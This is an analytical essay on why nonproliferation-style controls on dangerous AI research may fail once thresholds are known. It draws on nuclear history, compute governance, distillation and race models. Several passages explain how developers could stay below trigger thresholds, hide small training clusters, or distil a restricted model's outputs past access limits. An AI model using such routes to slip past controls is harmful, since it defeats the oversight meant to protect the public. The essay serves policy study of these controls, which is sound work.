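# Why nonproliferation-style controls on dangerous AI research may fail once capability thresholds are widely known

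## What nonproliferation controls are and what it means for a threshold to be known

Nonproliferation-style controls are rules meant to stop a dangerous technology from spreading to new holders. Governments deny them the key inputs, inspect the activity that owners declare and punish violations. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. Proposals to treat artificial intelligence (AI) similarly have gained support as developers warn of systems that could attack computer networks, help someone build a biological weapon or design their own successors.

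Any such scheme involves two thresholds. The capability threshold is the level of ability at which an AI system becomes dangerous enough to restrict. Regulators cannot measure that level directly, so they also need a trigger threshold, which is a measurable number, such as an amount of training computation, that brings a rule into force. Drink-driving law works the same way, in that the danger is a driver who cannot react in time, but the police measure alcohol in the breath. Drivers know the limit, and mostly that helps. The worry with AI is that a developer who knows the trigger threshold, and also knows that the dangerous capability is achievable and roughly how to achieve it, could do so without bringing the rule into force.

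### The nuclear model in its working parts

The nuclear system has five parts, which governments assembled over several decades. The base is a set of promises made under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. The five states that had tested a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise not to pass nuclear weapons on or help others make them. The other members, about 185, promise not to make or acquire any. In return, they may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and the five have committed to negotiate on disarmament.

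A promise alone is easy to break, so exporting governments also withhold what a state needs to build a bomb. A bomb requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and officials have long regarded getting that material as the main obstacle to building one. Exporting countries coordinate limits on sales of the relevant equipment through the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons report their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which runs a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards. A secret plant would not appear in those accounts, so many states have also accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives the agency more information and access to places outside the declared list. Searching for undeclared sites is harder than auditing declared ones.

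The last component is penalties. The IAEA can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those members are the same five recognised nuclear powers.

The parts of the system depend on each other. Denying material makes a weapons programme slow and bulky. The delay gives inspectors time to notice the programme, and the Security Council can then act on their findings. Without that delay, inspections and enforcement can do little. The record is better than many expected in the 1960s, when predictions ran to 25 or 30 nuclear-armed states within twenty years. There are nine today, although one of them, North Korea, joined the treaty, broke it, left and tested a bomb.

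### The AI vocabulary

Developers train a modern AI system by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over text, images or other data and adjusting the system slightly as they go. This computation is called compute. Engineers measure it by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, however many machines perform them.

Chip capacity is a separate quantity, often measured in H100-equivalents so that different chips can be compared. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers often use for training, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 of them need about a month to reach a total of 10^25 FLOP, and 1,000 need between nine and ten months. Limiting capacity is therefore different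 from limiting total computation, because a developer with few chips can still reach a large total by running them for longer.

Training a model produces a file of numbers called the model weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger model, which can be done without access to the stronger model's weights. Algorithmic efficiency describes how little compute a method needs to reach a given level of performance.

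### From uranium to chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest early case for controlling AI through its hardware. It divides the technical inputs into data, algorithms and compute, all of which require human expertise, and argues that compute is by far the easiest to govern. Large training runs often need thousands of specialised chips in a big, power-hungry data centre, so outsiders can detect them. Chips are physical objects, so sellers can withhold them, and their capacity is easy to measure. A few companies dominate several key steps in making them, which gives governments a few places to apply pressure. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages, because people can share them without giving anything up.

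The nuclear parts map onto AI roughly as follows.

| Element of AI | Nearest nuclear counterpart | What an authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Uranium and centrifuges | Count, license or withhold them |
| Data centres | Enrichment plants and reactors | Require owners to declare them, then inspect |
| Weights | A finished weapon, if weapons were as easy to copy as a file | Demand protection against theft; a leaked copy is beyond recall |
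| Methods | Weapon designs | Keep them secret, or restrict the research behind them |
| Researchers | Weapons scientists | License or forbid certain kinds of work |

The treaty promise would become a pledge not to train systems past some level. Penalties could include a few that nuclear inspectors never had. Sastry and colleagues discuss chips that an authority could restrict remotely, and arrangements that block a risky training run until several parties approve it. They warn that these ideas vary a good deal in readiness and that some still need basic research.

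The analogy is strong in the table's first two rows and weaker in the later ones. A state that wants a bomb must make or buy fissile material, however much physics its scientists know. But a group that steals the weights of a dangerous model doesn't need the chips or data to train one, only enough hardware for inference.

### Why some would limit research as well

Suppose governments capped compute and the cap held. As a first approximation, capability depends on the product C × A, where C is the compute a developer spends and A is algorithmic efficiency, or how well the developer uses it. Researchers often call this product effective compute. A cap limits C, but A can keep growing. If efficiency doubled every year (an invented rate, chosen for easy arithmetic), a developer who stayed at the cap for three years would end up with eight times the effective compute they had at the start.

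Sastry and colleagues list this problem among the limits of their own proposal, along with improvements in hardware and narrow models that are dangerous despite needing little compute. One of their examples is the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Researchers invented it with amounts of data and compute similar to what had been available before, so monitoring chip purchases would have shown nothing unusual.

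A regulator then has two ways to hold C × A steady. One is to keep lowering the cap, which eventually brings universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses under a regime meant for a few giant projects. Sastry and colleagues advise against regulating that broadly and would exempt small-scale computing entirely, partly to protect privacy. The other is to slow the growth of A, which is why some draft agreements also ban "restricted research", meaning AI research that advances dangerous capability or undermines verification (gathering evidence that a party is keeping its commitments).

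Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has already set itself a very small limit on research. It will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Safety and security work is exempt. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself draws the line between capability work and safety work, and that nobody outside can check. The objection is fair, and it would be stronger against a treaty between rivals. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but a research project consists of people, code and modest experiments, and its purpose may be clear only to those who run it.

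### Three kinds of knowledge

"The threshold is known" can mean several things, and they do different damage.

Feasibility knowledge is knowing that a capability can be achieved. A government considering an atomic bomb in 1940 had to accept that it might spend the money and get nothing. After August 1945, no government had that doubt. Such doubt is a reason not to try, and losing it weakens the promise on which the system rests, because more actors have reason to try and each has more reason to suspect that the others are trying. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent this. A developer can secure its model's weights and publish nothing about its training, but still reveal that a capability is achievable by demonstrating what the model does.

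An actor with recipe knowledge also knows roughly which methods and resources are enough. This mainly weakens the denial of inputs. A follower who knows which approach worked can skip many of the first team's failed attempts, order fewer chips and look for substitutes where sellers refuse. A smaller project is harder to find, which also weakens the search for undeclared sites. But recipe knowledge comes in degrees. Some of what a leading laboratory knows is tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by practice and cannot get from documents. A follower may have to acquire it slowly or hire someone who has it.

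Finally, trigger knowledge is knowing which number or activity brings scrutiny. It weakens controls at the inspection stage, because a developer who knows the reporting line can plan a project that stays below it. Legislators can hardly avoid revealing the line, since people cannot obey a limit that nobody has told them about.

A proposal from OpenAI shows how the kinds of knowledge overlap in practice. On 30 November 2026, it called for capability thresholds that developers could pass only after demonstrating adequate safeguards. OpenAI considers perplexity, combined with other evaluations, the most promising basis for setting these thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in twenty has a perplexity of 20, and a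 better model scores lower. OpenAI also decided to publish its own progress on perplexity. This would help regulators, but it would also help competitors learn how well a model can predict text and, once a perplexity limit existed, where scrutiny begins.

They would also know the measure's limits. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could in principle hold perplexity steady and put all its effort into those techniques.

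Public knowledge of a threshold also helps those trying to control the research. A demonstrated danger gives governments a reason to sign an agreement they would otherwise have dismissed as science fiction, and a public threshold lets everyone tell when someone has crossed it.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case that controls will fail once thresholds are widely known rests on five premises.

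1. **Knowledge spreads.** After one developer demonstrates a dangerous capability, others learn that it is possible and, with some delay, roughly how to reach it.
2. **The resources needed fall.** Better methods and cheaper hardware bring the capability within reach of smaller and poorer actors every year.
3. **Small projects are hard to see.** Below some size, a covert programme (forbidden work that a state or private group hides from the inspecting authority) gives off too few signs for anyone to find it reliably.
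4. **Permitted and forbidden work look alike.** The same chips, staff and code serve both, so even an inspector standing in the building may be unable to tell which is going on.
5. **The response comes too late.** By the time an authority has detected a violation, agreed on what it saw and acted, the violator already has the capability.

The conclusion is that some actor crosses the capability threshold in spite of the controls.

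The premises about falling resources and small projects can be combined by comparing two numbers. Let R be the resources that the dangerous capability requires, and S the enforcement breaking point, the project size below which a control measure stops working. Controls can hold while R is larger than S. Suppose, with invented figures, that R is 100,000 H100-equivalents today and S is 1,000. If R halves every year, it will fall to S in a little under seven years; if it halves every six months, in a little over three. Better detection would delay this by lowering S. If inspectors could find projects of 100 H100-equivalents, controls could hold for just over three more years at the slower pace. The argument therefore depends heavily on how fast R and S fall, and a critic who accepts that R is falling can still hold that S will fall as fast.

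Controls work if detecting a violation and responding to it together take less than the breakout time, which is the time a party would need to go from its permitted position to the forbidden capability. Otherwise the response comes too late. Knowing the recipe shortens breakout time, and so does a generous allowance of permitted chips, because a violator who already owns the hardware has less left to do. Permitted work that resembles forbidden work makes detection and response slower, since an accused party can always offer an innocent explanation and somebody has to investigate it.

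A defender of controls can answer the argument without refuting all five premises. If chips stay scarce and indispensable, spreading knowledge does limited harm, just as a physics student who understands how a bomb works still can't build one without plutonium. If covert projects still have to be large, they will remain visible. If a reliable test can distinguish forbidden from permitted computation, inspection becomes far easier.

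People also disagree about what would count as failure, which explains much of the dispute over whether nonproliferation "works." The conclusion here concerns whether some actor gets past the controls at some time. Four additional nuclear powers in half a century is tolerable if the aim was to keep the number small. Four violators would be a disaster if any one of them could do irreversible harm to everyone, as some people believe would be the case with AI systems far beyond human ability. Those who mainly want time to develop safeguards may be content with controls that last only five years.

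### What exists at the end of 2026

No binding limit on capability research exists. The closest thing the United States has to a treaty promise is an AI accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed with President Donald Trump in September. The accord is voluntary and mostly concerns measures such as internal and external safety audits, and Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

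So far, governments are only talking. In September the United States and China agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and on a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) includes both governments' official texts, which match almost word for word, except that Washington calls the subject "super intelligence". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

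At their meeting in Shenzhen later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Neither the dialogue nor the Shenzhen understanding limits training or gives either country the right to inspect the other.

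Denial of inputs is further along, although its purpose is to protect an American lead and no treaty backs it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington restricts China's access to high-end chips while licensing some sales, such as Nvidia's H200, and that it announced further curbs days before the Shenzhen summit. Enforcement is disputed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China, and that members of Congress want stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

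AI companies have begun to ask for limits themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers must improve their models more slowly. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposed principles for legislation, including outside evaluators who work inside the companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has begun to host such evaluators. This is about as close as the industry comes to inspection of a declared site, meaning a laboratory or data centre that its owner has reported and opened to checks.

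According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards, and would impose a wait of 60 to 90 days meant to keep a model from developing its own successor without human involvement. He still considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the voluntary 14-day version hopelessly inadequate and wants the race stopped outright. OpenAI's rival plan is vaguer on enforcement. Diario TI notes that it does not specify the first limit, who would verify compliance, or what would follow a breach.

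Congress may go further. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Senator Bernie Sanders intends to reintroduce a bill in January that would suspend advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements. It would also ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms for executives who break the law. As TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out, regulators would first have to decide at what point improvements across a broad range of abilities become unacceptable. That would mean setting a capability threshold that triggers the restrictions, and then publishing it.

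## How a demonstrated capability spreads to others

Knowing that a capability is achievable can be enough to change a rival's decision. Suppose a government is considering a project that costs 100 and would be worth 400 if it succeeded (the figures are invented). Its scientists put the odds of success at one in five, so the expected return is 80 and the government declines. Then another country publicly succeeds, and the scientists raise the odds to three in five. The expected return is now 240, so the government goes ahead even though no document has leaked.

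The early history of the atomic bomb is much like this. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, the American armed services at first took little interest in a fission weapon. Vannevar Bush, who organised wartime research, went through three scientific committees before one stated explicitly that a bomb might be feasible within a reasonable time. He waited for that statement before asking President Roosevelt to back a full-scale effort to find out. The Germans decided against a comparable project at about the same time.

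After Hiroshima, the Soviet Union turned a modest research effort into a top-priority programme. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, attributes this to both the proof that a bomb was possible and fear of the West. The two arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. France is a clearer example of the effect of proof, because Britain was no threat to it. Many in France had thought only a superpower could build a bomb, until Britain tested one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed itself to building its own.

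Fear can also start a race without a demonstration. The mistaken belief that Germany was trying to build an atomic bomb drove the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build one. If a laboratory hides its results, its rivals may overestimate its progress.

A demonstration can also reveal which approach to take. The Americans had pursued two bomb materials, uranium and plutonium, because they could not be sure either would work. In August 1945 their government published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project, which disclosed that the project had produced both. Soviet planners could then concentrate on plutonium without running an equally urgent uranium programme as insurance. MacKenzie counts this as a considerable help. The report revealed much less about the plutonium bomb itself, and Dennis ranks the chemistry and machining of plutonium among the project's real secrets.

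### Three physicists and a library

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore laboratory in California, one of America's two nuclear design centres, secretly began testing how much of the work of designing a nuclear weapon a newcomer could do from published sources. The laboratory's managers called the test the Nth Country Experiment, after the worry about which country would get the bomb next. The National Security Archive (2025) has published redacted records of the experiment.

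The laboratory chose two recent physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon that would, in small numbers, give a small nation "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use open literature and unclassified technical help, including time on the laboratory's computers. They had to avoid classified information, and they could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that experts' facial expressions could not give them hints.

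The three finished a draft report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, and held a "hypothetical test" in April 1967. They judged their design credible without a real explosion, but saw no way to do the same for a hydrogen bomb. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that the device would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. They noted that the wartime scientists had more people and more experience, but that they themselves had the advantages of knowing a bomb could be built and having two decades of new publications to read.

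The result is impressive but easy to overstate. Nobody built the device. The Nuclear Museum notes that two specialists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, critiqued the design, but censors removed so much of the critique that their objections are hard to make out. When asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, since these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

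The report's cost estimates matter more for the question of controls. Producing the plutonium would have been the main expense. A typical estimate was $60 million for the plant and about $10 million a year to run it, with several hundred staff. The weapon design, which three young men had worked out from library sources, was much cheaper.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the expensive part has since become much easier too. He writes about the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine that separates the kind of uranium a bomb needs from the rest. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that nearly any state could make the basic 1960s model without foreign assistance or controlled imports. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, according to MIT News'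 *3 Questions*. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries had succeeded with few people and modest technical means.

His explanation is that the basic centrifuge stayed the same while manufacturing improved. Making one took state-of-the-art tools in the 1950s, but ordinary industry had surpassed that standard by the 1970s and 1980s. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* includes a contractor's report that gave American officials early warning. It judged that a small secret plant "would not be too difficult" to build, although a less developed country would need outside help to do it quickly.

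Kemp's argument challenges the claim that knowledge is harmless so long as the material stays scarce. Material is scarce only while it is hard to make, and making it also depends on knowledge. The same reasoning applies to AI in one respect. Even as the frontier moves, any given capability threshold stays fixed, and the followers' general competence keeps rising towards it.

Even so, most of Kemp's countries never built a bomb, including Italy and Sweden, which developed centrifuges but went no further. He attributes this restraint to trade and security ties with countries that oppose proliferation, and to a widespread feeling that respectable states go without nuclear weapons. He still sees a role for export controls, which hamper more advanced centrifuges and other routes to bomb material, and which added to the troubles of badly organised programmes such as Libya's. A state with a centrifuge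 plant can still decide not to build a bomb, but an AI developer that has trained a system past the threshold already has the dangerous capability, so it has less opportunity to hold back.

### What the documents leave out

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) made the opposing case in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that bomb-making depends heavily on tacit knowledge. If so, a follower with a complete set of plans would still have to recreate much of the original work.

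The physicists who built the first atomic bomb underestimated how much engineering it would take. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the design problems. Less than three years later the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of their work was engineering that the physicists had assumed they could order from a supplier.

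Later programmes had the benefit of that work, and they still took longer. MacKenzie gives these approximate dates:

| Country | Weapon development began | First test | Help from earlier programmes |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known contact with weapon designers |
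| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training and equipment, but little on weapon design |

The Soviet and British cases are especially informative because both teams set out to copy the American bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had given Soviet intelligence a diagram and description of the plutonium bomb, but Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, said his scientists still had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain had more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos, including Fuchs, and they compiled a working manual from memory. They could list the bomb's parts but often didn't know how to make them, and the weapon they eventually tested differed from the one they had meant to duplicate. Decades later, according to American officials, Pakistan received a proven design from China and still needed several years to master it.

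This evidence has weaknesses, several of which MacKenzie points out. Every country in the table also had to produce its own bomb material, so nobody knows how long the design work alone would have taken. The countries also differed in how much effort they made, and British organisations were slow to release skilled staff. As far as anyone can tell, the first foreign tests all worked, which is odd if the missing skill was so hard to recreate. Livermore, by contrast, had full access to Los Alamos's documents but chose to try something new, and its first two tests failed. Hidden skill may matter less to someone who copies conservatively than to someone who wants a better bomb. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

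Dennis seems about right that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme fail more often, cost more and finish later, but probably does not stop it. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) describes how Iran's centrifuges kept destroying themselves and the engineers couldn't work out why. The assemblers had been handling the parts with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance the rotors. Iran lost some machines and probably weeks of work before learning that the assemblers needed gloves. Carrigan also found that successful states almost never hired foreign experts for significant work. They sent their own young scientists to laboratories abroad and brought them home.

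Kemp and the Edinburgh sociologists disagree less than they seem to. Both accept that followers can reproduce a demonstrated capability, but they differ over how long it takes, partly because they are considering different periods and different machines.

### How far the argument reaches into software

The tacit-knowledge argument barely applies to model weights. MacKenzie writes that two bombs made to the same design can differ because materials vary and the original workers have left, so somebody has to judge whether the difference matters. A copied weights file is identical to the original, and running the model takes none of the skill that went into training it.

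Training a comparable model from a description of the method is closer to what the British faced. Published papers tend to leave out the failed attempts and the judgement behind the choice of data. However, a software team can test an idea on a small model within days, whereas the British had to keep recasting explosives that shrank unevenly in the mould. Tools also come to replace skills. Dennis describes PCR, a method of copying DNA that at first worked only for the one technician in each laboratory with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine to do it. Similarly, software that anyone can download now does much of the routine work of training a model. The largest runs remain an exception, because a mistake can waste weeks on thousands of chips and few engineers have been through several such runs, though those who have can change employers.

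A demonstrated capability can spread within months. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid the model's raw reasoning and withheld the details of its method, but it revealed that reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for successful attempts, was behind the improvement, and that results kept rising with more training and more reasoning time. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 on several mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek also published the model's weights and an account of how it had trained the model.

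DeepSeek followed o1 in four months, while the Soviet Union took four years to follow the American bomb. The comparison makes DeepSeek's speed look somewhat more impressive than it was. DeepSeek already had a strong base model, a stock of chips and researchers who had been applying reinforcement learning to mathematics before o1 appeared, so o1 may have done more to confirm their approach than to suggest it. Because DeepSeek was already a skilled laboratory, its speed is weak evidence of what a small group or a state without an AI industry could do in the same time.

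The release of R1 also let everyone else download a model comparable to o1. The open-model lag is the time between a closed model reaching a given level and the release of a comparable model with downloadable weights. For o1, the lag was four months from the preview and under seven weeks from the full version, released in December. Test scores can make the lag look shorter than it is, because developers tune their models to well-known tests. But once the weights are public, people can use the model without knowing how to train it, and an authority that had hoped to control the few laboratories able to train such a model has to consider everyone able to run it.

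Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had seen evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, that is, training on their outputs. Distillation has no real nuclear counterpart. Selling access to a model's answers is enough to make it possible, even if the owner publishes nothing and no employee leaks anything. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, describes a mild and open case, Microsoft's Phi models, which trained partly on textbook-style questions written by an OpenAI model. The Phi models matched or beat rivals about twice their size on some tests.

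A company can make distillation harder by refusing certain customers, limiting how many questions each can ask, and watching for accounts that question a model systematically. It can also withhold the model's reasoning and sell only the answers, as OpenAI did with o1. None of these measures is complete, because customers can still use the answers as training data. The follower does need a decent model to start from, and copying answers is more useful for catching up with the teacher than for overtaking it. But if the teacher has already crossed the capability threshold, catching up is enough to undermine the controls.

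Kembery lists small models, distillation and falling training costs among the ways AI could move beyond the reach of controls on large data centres. He is cautious about timing and warns that progress in shrinking models may hit an unknown limit. It is reasonable to conclude that a leading AI developer's unwritten skill delays a competent rival, probably by months. It may delay weaker followers longer, but the record is too short to say by how much.

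### What racers know about one another

When a capability spreads faster, races also become closer, and a close race may be more dangerous even if every participant understands the risk. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an influential model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains and extends that model.

Several teams race to build a transformative AI system. Each has a random capability *c* between zero and a maximum, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* measures enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at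 *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that all teams know one another's capabilities, and that the leader is ahead of the next team by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the follower must choose a safety level below *s* − Δ. That is worth doing if *s* − Δ is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, its payoff if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between teams. So the follower tries to overtake whenever *es* is greater than Δ. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/*e*, the highest level at which the follower has no reason to overtake, or at 1 if its lead is large enough. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.1, the winner's system has a 10% chance of being safe.

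If two teams have full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's, each has an even chance of winning. A little more safety makes disaster less likely in the half of cases where a team wins, but lowers its chance of winning. The two effects balance at a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%. With full information, the average lead is one third, so average safety is also one third and the risk rises to 67%. In this example, the risk is also 67% if each team knows only its own capability.

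Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman concluded that more information can increase the danger, because a team that knows it is barely ahead cuts safety to stay there, whereas an uninformed team hedges. But in a quarter of the informed races the lead is more than one half, and the winner is safer than it would have been without the information. The effect of publicity therefore depends on how close the race is, and revealing a large lead could reassure everyone. The model also lets each team choose only once, whereas a real laboratory could change course after news of a rival.

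People in a laboratory experiment behaved broadly as this kind of model would suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' position in the race affected how willing they were to take unsafe steps. Participants were more careful when their private risk was high, but they still made some unsafe choices. Their general appetite for risk, measured separately, was a poor predictor of their behaviour. The experiment was an idealised game, and the directors of a real company also have lawyers and shareholders to consider, but the results suggest that replacing reckless people with cautious ones wouldn't be enough to prevent unsafe choices.

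All of this concerns knowledge of where rivals stand. Knowing where the danger begins may well have the opposite effect, and a condition in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) helps explain why. In one version of its model, a firm that stops at technology level *t* earns profits but still faces a yearly chance of disaster, λ. The firm discounts future profits at a rate *r*. It stops once the percentage gain in profit from a small further advance is no greater than λ′/(*r* + λ), where λ′ is the extra risk from that advance.

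A firm holds back only when its next step adds risk, so a severe danger that further steps don't increase restrains no one. Suppose *r* is 5% and one more step adds one percentage point of yearly risk. If the existing risk is 5%, the firm stops unless the step would raise its profit by more than 10%. If the existing risk is already 45%, a gain of just over 2% is enough to keep it going, because it has little future profit left to lose. If risk rose sharply at a level that everyone could see, λ′ would be large there, and each firm would have its own reason to stop just short of it.

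A convincing demonstration can remove a reason for restraint by reducing doubt about what is achievable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that either pause or race towards superintelligence at an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe. The model includes uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, which can leave both countries unsure of winning. Greater certainty might encourage a confident front-runner to race.

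## Why a fixed limit goes out of date or is designed around

Legislators who want to limit AI training have to write down a number, and developers go on improving their methods afterwards. If a capability takes C₀ operations to train today, and algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of g every year, then the number of operations it takes after t years is

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

Suppose a dangerous model takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The figure is invented but realistic, since the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year, so the training run would take roughly 40,000 H100s a year. Sixteen H100s, which fit in one cabinet, have 1/2,500 of that capacity. They will be enough once g^t reaches 2,500, which takes ln 2,500 / ln g years.

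| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Years until 16 H100s are enough |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | 30 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 6 | 4.4 |
| 16 | 2.8 |

The rate of 1.3 represents a case where governments have suppressed most of the research that makes training cheaper. The other rates are close to published estimates for a world where no one tries to suppress that research.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also refers to a cluster of sixteen. It is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. Monitoring would start at 10^22 FLOP, which MIRI expects sixteen H100s to reach in about a week. An authority would have great trouble finding a cluster that small.

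The formula overstates what a small developer can do. It is based on the assumptions that g stays constant, that the small developer knows every improvement the big ones have made, and that those improvements work as well on a small run as on a huge one. It also leaves out memory limits. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte, and sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total. Training usually needs several times as much memory as the weights alone, so a model of that size wouldn't fit, although a more efficient model might be smaller.

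However, the formula leaves out the falling price of chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an estimate that the performance per dollar of AI hardware doubles about every two years. Combined with g = 3, this makes the cost of a given capability fall more than fourfold a year.

A limit meant to hold capability steady would have to fall by a factor of g each year. At g = 3, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to come down to 10^23 in a little over four years. People who draft treaties know this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes one by Miotti and Wasil in which member states would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Between meetings a year apart, the effective compute available at the ceiling would triple at g = 3 and grow sixteenfold at g =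 16. Each revision would also need the consent of governments whose companies might lose from it.

### How fast efficiency improves

Estimates of g differ by more than a factor of ten. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, which implies a g of about 1.7. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 language-model evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, which implies a g of nearly 3. The 95% interval of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a g of roughly 1.8 to 5.3.

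Later estimates are higher and vaguer. Anson Ho, who also led the 2024 study, collects several of them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an article from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The highest estimate below comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

| Estimate | Central value of g | Range |
|---|---|---|
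| Ho and colleagues, as first published | about 3 | 1.8–5.3 (95%) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), main method | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across model families) |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10 | 2–400 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |
| MIRI, overall expectation for the next year | 20 | 2–200 (80%) |

The ranges are wide partly because there is little data. One common method picks a level of ability and fits a trend to the models that reached it with less and less compute, but each trend may rest on only a handful of models. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. Extending that pair into a yearly trend would give an improvement of 5^12, or about 240 million times. Other estimates fit a statistical model to all the data at once, so their results depend on that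 model's assumptions. Ho concedes that one of his papers assumed every laboratory had equally good methods at any given time. Relaxing that assumption might make the growth rate as much as nine times slower.

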